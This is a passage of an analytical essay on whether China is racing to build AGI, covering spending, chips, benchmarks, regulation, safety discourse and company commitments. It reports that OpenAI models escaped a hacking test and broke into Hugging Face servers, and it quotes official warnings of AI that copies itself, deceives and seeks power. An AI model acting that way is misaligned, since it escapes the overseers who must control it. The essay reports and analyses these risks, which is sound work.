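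A state AI investment fund put one billion yuan into DeepSeek's funding round, about 2% of the total. This makes the state a part-owner of a company that openly pursues AGI, but if the government had chosen DeepSeek to win a race, it would probably have wanted a much larger role.

Admissions of weakness tend to be more credible than boasts, though they can also support a case for more help. At AGI-Next, Lin gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within three to five years, and called that estimate very optimistic. Yao named OpenAI as the company most likely to discover the next major method. Tang suggested that the government could help researchers find more time for real innovation, and the moderator ended the panel by calling for more money and compute for China's AGI industry.

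State policy affects what both camps say. Qian describes academics who present their own interest in AGI as a service to official goals by writing about how it could help manufacturing or public data management. The sceptics have an equally good reason to echo the state. When Gong says that spreading AI matters more than AGI, he is repeating government policy, so we can infer little from his remark about what he would say if the policy changed.

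One report suggests that foreign competition influences these companies. *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) attributes DeepSeek's decision to raise outside money to alarm at an American model. If the report is right, a rival's progress gave DeepSeek an incentive to race. That alone would not show that beating Anthropic to AGI is DeepSeek's main purpose, and it would not be evidence of the Chinese state's motives.

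### AGI without superintelligence?

In Shanghai, Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Chinese companies may still believe in superintelligence.

Some leading figures in Chinese AI do talk about superintelligence. Wu has made it Alibaba's stated goal. Tang told AGI-Next that computers' storage, programming and search abilities might together produce a superintelligence that exceeds people in certain areas, and that AI might one day become conscious. Yao recalled that the first slide of talks he gave in 2022 and 2023 was about what artificial superintelligence would need. Liang told investors that AI could go beyond everything humans know, but that it might have limits nobody can see yet.

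These speakers seem less inclined than many Americans to expect a sudden leap. Yao and Liang both described gradual change, and Lin said that even ChatGPT had felt like steady progress to the people who build such models. Learning through robots would be slower still. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive gradually has less reason to see a race in the strict sense, in which the first company to build it wins permanently. Liang also told investors that model companies would differ only in time and cost, and that none would make windfall profits. But he expects progress to become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research. If that happens, a lead of a few months could start to grow, and he would have a much stronger reason to want to be first.

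## Do spending, computing power and regulation match the words?

China's spending, chips and regulation are a useful check on what its leaders and founders have said. A government can easily write AGI into a plan, and a founder may raise money by promising to build it. Building it would probably take a great deal of money and a very large number of chips in one place. A state racing in the strict sense would direct both to its best laboratories and avoid rules that slowed them down.

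### How much money, and for what

In January 2025 the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, announced one trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. Officials from the main economic ministries attended the launch, as did the heads of Zhipu and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The bank's chairman called large AI models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security", according to ChinaTalk.

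The sum is large, but part of it will be loans, bonds and leases that companies have to pay back. It also covers much more than AGI research, since projects that apply AI to robots, drones, biomanufacturing or new materials qualify. But the chairman named computing centres in China's eight designated AI hubs as a priority, so some of the money should help companies train large models. ChinaTalk's sceptic doubts that cautious state banks will put much of it into research that may fail.

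| Spending | Total | Per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China programme | 1 trillion yuan over five years | 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) | Loans, shares, insurance and other finance for the whole AI industry |
| National chip fund, third round | $47 billion | $9.4 billion, if spent over five years | Domestic semiconductors of all kinds |
| State fund for AI start-ups | $8.2 billion | $1.6 billion, if spent over five years | Young companies building models and applications |
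| Alibaba's plan of early 2025 | 380 billion yuan over three years | 127 billion yuan ($17.5 billion) | Cloud and AI hardware |
| Alibaba at its rate of late 2026 | 50.5 billion yuan in one quarter | 202 billion yuan (about $30 billion) | All capital spending |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | – | $725 billion planned for 2026 | All capital spending, much of it on data centres |

Adding the Chinese rows together could count the same money twice, because a Bank of China loan might pay for a data centre that also appears in a company's accounts. The start-up fund figure comes from RAND, which also lists compute vouchers among China's policy tools. The vouchers cover part of a company's bill for renting chips. Like state venture capital, they give many companies a little help. Singer and Sheehan note that the government has long spread its funds across inland provinces where private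 investors were absent. Spreading money this widely suits a policy of diffusion much better than a push for one giant model.

Alibaba has changed its plans more than the state has. Its 380 billion yuan plan was more than it had invested in the decade to 2024. In May 2026 it said it would exceed that figure but gave no new one, according to The Standard's *Alibaba to exceed planned AI spending and says margin is secondary*. By August its chief executive planned to go "well beyond" it, NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's Profit Dives 75% After Amping Up AI Spending* reports. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that capital spending rose 60% in the September quarter, while the company's shares were down about 40% for the year and more cash was leaving the business than coming in.

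Alibaba's spending shows confidence in demand for AI, but the company could have that confidence without expecting AGI. Its revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the same quarter, so it has paying customers for the data centres it is building.

American companies spend far more. When ChinaTalk staged its debate, the latest figures were for 2024, when Amazon spent $77.8 billion and Microsoft $75.6 billion. The $725 billion in the table comes from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, which Tom's Hardware published after first-quarter results in 2026. That averages about $181 billion per company, or six times Alibaba's current rate.

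Stanford University's AI Index puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed figure, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. This comparison exaggerates the difference because, as Stanford warns, the Chinese figure leaves out much state money. It must also leave out most of what companies spend on their own data centres, since it comes to less than about $14 billion and Alibaba alone had planned to spend more than that each year.

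Chinese start-ups are also less short of money than they were. Apart from DeepSeek, whose value was unknown, no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion in early 2025. DeepSeek alone raised more than twice that amount in 2026.

### Small clusters and scattered chips

The industry ministry's funding round for AGI, which came after the Politburo's 2023 statement, gives a better idea of officials' intentions than the totals do. The ministry called for data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, by 2025. ChinaTalk's sceptic calls this a rounding error next to American clusters of 100,000 GPUs.

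Cluster size matters because the chips training a model must constantly exchange results, so developers want them close together on very fast connections. Researchers measure the total work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The next table assumes that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is reasonable for a good Nvidia chip of the kind American laboratories used in 2023. Its estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

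| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,024 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months | About a day |
| Largest Chinese models to October 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 years | 6 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 years | 19 days |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 39 years | 5 months |

A cluster of 1,024 good chips could have trained the model that made DeepSeek famous. But if the ministry had wanted to overtake the Americans by building larger models, it would have asked for more chips. It may have wanted to give many teams a start, as the state did with an earlier AI "megaproject" that spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects.

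According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, Chinese chips were also scattered across many small clusters, some barely used. RAND finds that the state has allocated chips to companies inefficiently. Beijing's remedy is a national computing network that pools capacity from public and private data centres. This helps a hospital or a small company find somewhere to run a model, but it helps much less with training a very large one, because the chips are still in different cities.

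### Cannot or will not?

China has no giant clusters, perhaps because its companies and officials do not think they are worth building, or perhaps because they want them but lack the chips. In ChinaTalk's debate, the believer says companies would build 100,000-chip clusters if they could buy the hardware. The sceptic replies that, by one estimate, China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but that no investor gathered them in one place.

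The total number of chips did not rule out a much bigger model, which gives the sceptic some support. Even at a quarter of the speed assumed in the table, 100,000 of those chips in one place could have done, in five months, about six times as much computing as the largest known Chinese training run.

Practical problems might have, though, because the chips belonged to many owners, who needed them to serve customers, and different makes are hard to combine. When RAND published its study in June 2025, developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei's hardware. The estimates are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* says nobody has a high-confidence figure for China's total compute, because satellite images of data centres do not show which chips are inside or how heavily their owners use them.

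A change in chip supply helps to separate the two explanations. If a lack of chips limits companies, they should take any they can get, and losing access should hurt their frontier models. If a lack of belief limits them, losing some chips should hardly affect those models.

Chinese companies have acted as though the supply of chips was holding them back. They stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export controls took full effect, smuggled chips, and built or rented data centres abroad, from Malaysia to Mexico. Singer and Sheehan judge that the early controls had only a modest effect, because of the stockpiling and because Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could still sell to China. Later restrictions seem to have had a larger effect. In 2025, after Washington tightened its rules on the H20, one of those weaker chips, Singer and Sheehan thought a shortage of high-end chips might be delaying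 DeepSeek's next model.

In autumn 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting compute to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia then had spare capacity, and that Zhipu postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. The spare capacity suggests that Chinese customers had been renting more compute than companies with little interest in frontier models would.

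Domestic chips cannot yet fill the gap. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, but Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT runs models at 2 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) at low precision, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin. The Huawei chip also has half the memory. Qian therefore rejects the popular idea that China's plentiful electricity will decide the outcome. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but China is short of advanced chips and memory.

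The state has to be judged by a different test, whether it will give up other goals to get more compute. RAND describes the trade-off Chinese companies face between training better models soon and becoming less vulnerable to sanctions later. By limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, the government chose to reduce that vulnerability, which would be an odd choice if it expected AGI within a couple of years.

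The leading companies are therefore largely unable to race, while the state is more unwilling than unable. If Huawei's production grows, officials will have to decide whether to spread the new chips around the provinces or send a large share to one or two laboratories, and that decision will be a better test of the state's intentions.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In a more recent comparison, which Tom's Hardware cited in late November 2026, Epoch put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

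Government testers have reached similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). This compares open-weight models with closed ones in a single field, so it measures China against America only indirectly. The gap was also somewhat longer on extended tasks. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In April it had put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

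The Axios headline refers to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's flagship of a few weeks earlier in one popular ranking that July. Other measures make the gap look even smaller. Stanford's index said it had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model on the LiveBench test, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

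These results can all be right, because scores bunch together near the top of a test and a lead of two or three points may represent half a year's work. Benchmarks also make companies that are behind look closer to the leaders than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and says GLM-5.3 is probably good at a narrower range of tasks than its American rivals. The gap between countries is better measured in months, and the best current estimate is six or seven.

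The gap may now be growing. By late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, another composite of benchmarks, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which accounts for some of the gap. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months if American companies also succeed in stopping distillation, but this is a projection.

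The gap, whether five months or nine, is weak evidence of whether China is racing. China's largest training runs used about as much compute as Epoch estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That is about a twenty-fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Developers who can learn from the leader's work can stay close on that much compute without racing. Likewise, if new American restrictions widen the gap, that will not be evidence that Chinese developers have lost interest in AGI.

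### When Beijing tightens and loosens control

Regulation is a better guide to the state's priorities, because officials can change it without buying chips. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods and find that leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy drive policy.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
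| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of around 6.5% | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident, after success in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules for chatbots; delay to a national AI law |
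| Since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Signs of tightening, alongside a push for wider use |

The two influences now point in opposite directions for the first time, so the pattern gives no clear prediction. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of control. Provincial officials were reportedly screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leadership, and some of the company's staff had handed over their passports. The government had also ordered companies to label AI-generated content.

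Four periods are a small basis for a general rule, and the first fits only partly, because regulation was light even though the economy was healthy. Technological confidence seems to matter more than growth. The account does fit the softening of the draft chatbot rules in 2023. A government that puts catching up ahead of control when it is behind is responding to its rivals, but one would not expect a racing government to tighten control once it had caught up.

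Licensing shows how that control burdens AI companies. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until months later, after the Cyberspace Administration had finished its rules and granted a licence. By 2024 officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others with sets of questions, many about Chinese politics and Xi Jinping. They also inspected training data, and companies had to keep lists of thousands of sensitive keywords and update them weekly, according to Portfolio's *Ilyenre sem volt még példa* (2024). Rules that took effect in November 2025 require a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of test questions designed to draw out forbidden answers, the news agency 24.KG reports, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

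OpenAI and Anthropic faced no such political test at home. But the Chinese system has become quicker with practice. The Cyberspace Administration registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write the 2025 rules, and the *Journal* found that Beijing was trying not to press the industry too hard. A laboratory needs the licence to offer a service to the public but can keep training its next model while it waits, so licensing delays sales and user feedback more than it delays research.

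### Powerful open-weight models in 2026

Until the second half of 2026, the Chinese government did little about models that anyone could download. ChinaTalk's writers detected no scrutiny when Zhipu published GLM-5.2 or when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that officials already had the power to stop such releases, and infers that they were not worried enough to use it. Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed in the spring seems to have been a business one, because DeepSeek and Moonshot kept publishing theirs. Alibaba reversed that decision in August but then released its next flagship without weights.

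In July, though, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Companies also began to show more caution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, and first warned organisations about flaws in their systems.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of which concern AI (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A company would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. No released Chinese model is known to have met the compute threshold,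 but four had met the parameter threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Foreigners could still use the models through apps and paid online access. The draft does not cover weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final.

The public had until 15 November to comment, but one part applied at once. Companies now have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the list had required. Tencent and Moonshot soon adjusted by reducing the hacking abilities of the models they released in November, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply of open models, but has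 not yet done so.

The timing fits Singer and Sheehan's account, since the ministries acted after a summer in which Chinese models had come unusually close to American ones. The motive is less clear. One proposed ban covers tools for attacking critical infrastructure, which most governments would want to restrict. The licences for leading models look more like a way to protect valuable technology, and the same list already covers rare-earth processing and battery materials, where China wants to keep its advantage.

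A state racing to build advanced AI might keep its best models from foreigners. But the draft lets Chinese laboratories train models of any size, and it came late. For nearly two years after R1, Beijing let them publish their most capable systems and much of how they worked, so any American competitor could study them for free.

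## What does Chinese discussion of AI safety reveal?

A government that feared losing control of AI might hold back even if it had all the chips it wanted. Chinese officials have described that danger in increasingly direct terms since 2024, and by late 2026 it had appeared in a speech by Xi and in *Qiushi*. Some readers take this as a sign that Beijing would welcome a slowdown, while others think the officials mainly want to protect the Party or impress foreigners. The texts vary considerably in authority and do not all describe the same danger.

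### Loss of control in official texts

The most explicit descriptions of AI escaping human control come from technical officials. In September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and the national computer emergency team published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, they wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, and that such a system might compete with humans for control.

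The September 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The September 2026 version noted that AI was getting better at acting on people's behalf, dealing with the physical world and deceiving, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026).

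However, the framework is non-binding (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). It covers many other risks, and the standards that followed it have been more conventional. A national standard on generative AI from April 2025 lists 31 risks under five headings (content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability), none of which covers a model that copies itself.

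The government has also begun planning for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which they define as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. That is a strong inference to draw from the list, which also includes data security. TC260's emergency guide for generative AI services, issued that September, covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

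In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must get better at spotting, interrupting and reversing an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. These precautions are useful, but a company selling an agent that handles customers' money would want most of them anyway.

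Xi himself spoke about AI safety on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls it his most substantive speech on AI so far. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. But much of the wording was old. Xi had asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response at the Politburo study session of April 2025, and Chinese diplomats had used the phrase about human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Irene Zhang, one of ChinaTalk's writers, doubts that Xi uses such speeches to give the regulator specific instructions.

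Xi also compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website wrote that AI would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. The risks the commentator named were biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misuse of data.

Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, gave a longer list of risks in a December *People's Daily* article on Xi's remarks, placing loss of control alongside hallucinations and deepfakes. He proposed closer monitoring, audit trails and human backup for high-risk systems, with lighter rules for the rest. Nothing he proposed would limit how capable a model can become. The article is an ordinary signed piece by a provincial official and does not set policy, but it shows how officials might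 turn Xi's sentence into administrative measures.

### The spy chief and the Party journal

State security minister Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, described a different threat in an essay published on 13 September 2026. It appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration manages. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a *New York Times* report, calls the essay the most detailed and highest-level account yet of how Beijing sees AI's security risks. The essay deserves attention because a minister wrote it under his own name about his own field, though it ranks below a Party or State Council document.

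Chen put political security first. He wrote that hostile forces could use deepfakes, bots and AI-written rumours to "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", as translated in Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Vesti summarised his other concerns, which included attacks on critical infrastructure, foreign spying, technology export restrictions and the use of AI in war. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as cyber threats.

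The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) describes Chen's essay as a warning about runaway AI. Fuller accounts suggest that he was mostly worried about people using AI against China. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that he does not mention human extinction. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that the essay accurately reflects private thinking inside Xi's government. Outsiders rarely learn whether public and private views match, so this would be valuable if true, but it comes from one anonymous person.

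The *Qiushi* article of November 2026, published a few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, is much closer to what American researchers worry about. It describes an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is somewhat ambiguous, and some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article does not call for slowing down.

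Other Party publications had taken different positions only months earlier. In June, the Party theory periodical *Red Flag Manuscripts* published an essay by Yang Jianlei that dismissed panic about machines replacing people as a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang called AI a tool of production with no independent consciousness.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website responded by calling loss of control a real risk. But it blamed America's market-led approach to AI and said that refusing to develop the technology was certainly not the answer.

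The November article may mark a change in the Party's thinking, or it may be one more contribution to an unsettled debate. Zhang Hongshi wrote about loss of control in *People's Daily* two weeks later without mentioning an intelligence explosion. If the term "intelligence explosion" starts appearing in Politburo readouts or ministry documents, the evidence of a change will be much stronger.

### How common is the concern?

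In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by prominent experts and officials in both countries. For China, they first searched for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, then used the results to find further keywords, such as the Chinese terms for existential risk and alignment. They prioritised officials and academics at institutions that advise the government.

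Scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". In 2024, TC260 told providers of generative AI to be cautious about any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, signed an international statement that year warning of catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes.

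This shows that some well-placed Chinese experts are worried, but not how many. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security, and they say they did not try to describe the debate over how likely such risks are. Their search could have found much the same quotations whether one in fifty Chinese experts was worried or half were. They describe the scholars concerned about existential risk as an influential minority. They also found fears in the Chinese material, but not in the American, that AI will produce content that violates socialist values or encourages people to overthrow the system.

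Siddiqui and co-authors (2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries, reading them in the original languages and sorting their contents by type of risk and method of governance. This method shows what institutions write about better than a search for alarming quotations would. The two countries' documents overlapped on topics including transparency and the reliability of AI systems. Regulators almost anywhere would share those concerns, so we can learn little from the overlap about whether officials in either country fear a catastrophe.

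Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, tracks Chinese safety research, policy and company practice in its *State of AI Safety in China* surveys. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, its founder, Brian Tse, says Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. Concordia is well placed to know, but its work brings it into contact with the Chinese researchers who care most about safety, and their views may not be typical.

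A few people also account for many of the best-known warnings, so several sources can reflect the concern of a single scientist. Wasil and Durgin, for example, quote Zeng Yi, the scientist building AI from spiking neural networks. In January 2026 *People's Daily* published a dialogue with him about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. That July he told a forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction, according to the news site Guancha (2026).

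### What companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix vulnerabilities. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. The update added a call for closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse.

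These promises leave the companies a lot of freedom. Leading American developers commonly publish frontier safety policies, in which they say in advance what dangerous abilities they will test for, what result would count as too dangerous, and what they will do if a model reaches that point. A company that has only promised to test its models can find a serious problem and still decide to go ahead.

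In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a detailed model for a frontier safety policy. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead the developer to restrict further development or release. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Companies do not have to adopt it, but Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make frontier safety policies compulsory. They find that existing rules mainly address content and security, though the testing and monitoring those rules require could be extended to catastrophic risks.

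It is hard to tell how much testing already happens in private. DeepSeek has reportedly checked its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang suspects that the Cyberspace Administration knows more about new models than it learns from its formal tests, because it is probably in close contact with the labs. Her colleague Aqib Zakaria doubts that regulators check for cyber or biological capabilities.

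After talking with Chinese AI researchers, Lily Ottinger, also of ChinaTalk, thought they would make models exactly as safe as the law required. They are short of compute, and extra safety work uses some of it. She suspected that some of their interest in safety came from wanting a place in an international community that cares about it. This is one visitor's impression, but it fits the evidence that the companies' most demanding commitments are voluntary.

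### Why many Chinese developers are less worried

Some engineers at China's leading laboratories told the *Journal* that an existential threat seemed distant. Their own models trailed American ones by months or more, and they thought the technology was still at an early stage. Qian told the same reporters that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. She also said that Chinese researchers lack the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. If more advanced models do behave more dangerously, concern in China could rise quickly as Chinese models improve.

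jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but do not yet take superintelligence as seriously, and that this shapes how they think about risk. An AI that does the work of a good engineer can cause plenty of harm, but it is easier to imagine keeping it under control than something far more capable than any human. Zakaria offers a related explanation for official attitudes. He thinks Beijing treats AI much like the internet, as something to spread as widely as possible while keeping good security.

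Many Chinese commentators also distrust the people giving the warnings. In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported the idea. *China Daily* described their support as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering".

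Amodei wanted to keep restricting chip exports, and Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that he wanted to slow China's progress enough to widen the American lead. Chinese officials had reason to reject this proposal whether or not they believed his warnings about the danger, because it would leave China further behind. The hostile reaction is therefore weak evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the risk.

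### Three explanations for safety talk

Officials might talk about AI safety because they fear a catastrophe, because they want to protect Party rule, or because it helps China's diplomacy. These motives can coexist, but each would lead to somewhat different behaviour.

| Main motive | What we would expect to see | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe, strong enough to slow development | Compulsory tests for dangerous abilities, limits on training, and costly delays | The framework's repeated warnings; guidelines on agents; emergency planning | No known limits on training; frontier safety policies remain voluntary |
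| Protecting Party rule | The strictest rules on political content, and close supervision of companies | Chatbot licensing; the order of risks in Chen's essay | Warnings about AI copying itself or threatening human survival |
| Diplomatic positioning | More safety talk abroad than at home, especially before summits, and few costly promises | Xi's international audience; his criticism of American policy in the same speech | Detailed Chinese-language guidance for developers, updated every year |

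The first explanation matters most for a possible slowdown, but officials' actions support it least. The precautions that Zhipu, Tencent and Moonshot took with their models in 2026 concerned cyberattacks. Chinese officials are not publicly known to have stopped a training run because they feared losing control of the model. The Trump administration's actions show little sign of this fear either. In September, Trump repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development, the Los Angeles Times reported.

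The aim of protecting Party rule better explains which rules are binding. The political tests for chatbots are compulsory, while the warning about AI seeking power appears in non-binding guidance. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. That need could slow product releases, but it gives the Party no obvious reason to avoid building a very powerful system it trusts. If anything, Chen's essay suggests that depending on foreign AI would be more dangerous.

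Still, warnings about AI copying itself do not help with censorship, and the technical officials who wrote them kept them in later versions. Some of these officials are probably worried about the risk itself. A one-party state also has a particular reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, because it would not obey the Party either. Officials could support the same safeguards whether they fear catastrophe or want to protect Party rule.

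Diplomacy probably affects the timing and tone of some statements. After calling for human control, Xi objected to countries stretching the idea of national security and putting their own security above that of others, which the *Journal* took as a criticism of American chip controls. The 2026 framework came out ten days before a planned Trump–Xi meeting, but the meeting may not explain the timing, since the two earlier versions also came out in September. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the *New York Times* that Chen's essay drew a red line before talks with Washington, because Beijing would not trade political security for an international safety agreement. A government that only wanted to sound cooperative would have had little reason to publish the essay then.

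### Why fear of catastrophe is compatible with racing

Even if Chinese leaders sincerely fear advanced AI, they may still race to build it. In a made-up example, they think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if China and the United States both hurry. If only China slowed down, American companies would carry on, and the chance might fall only to 8%. China would be giving up its position in AI for a reduction of two percentage points. If both countries slowed down and the chance fell to 2%, slowing down would look much more worthwhile. The same fear could therefore lead a government to race when it expects to be the only one slowing down, and to negotiate when it expects the other side to keep its word.

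Beijing's reaction to Claude Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, was a smaller example. The *Journal* reports that Chinese officials were alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match it. Their worry about what AI could do made them want Chinese companies to build more capable AI. Zhipu said in August that it had matched Mythos.

Some individual scientists and founders also combine concern about AI's risks with interest in building advanced AI. Andrew Yao signed a warning about existential risk and has also discussed how to build AGI. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself. He also promised to invest in what he called "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research on how AI makes decisions. If Zhipu does both, it will take safety much more seriously while moving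 faster towards the kind of system that *Qiushi* warned about.

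## What do Chinese military writings and purchases show?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) compares itself with the United States more openly than China's civilian planners do. *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century, and that it considers AI essential to that goal. Racing requires, among other things, a motive that names a rival, and neither the AI Plus text nor the Politburo readouts named one. But the PLA could want better drones and faster targeting than the US military has without wanting AGI.

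### What "intelligentized warfare" means

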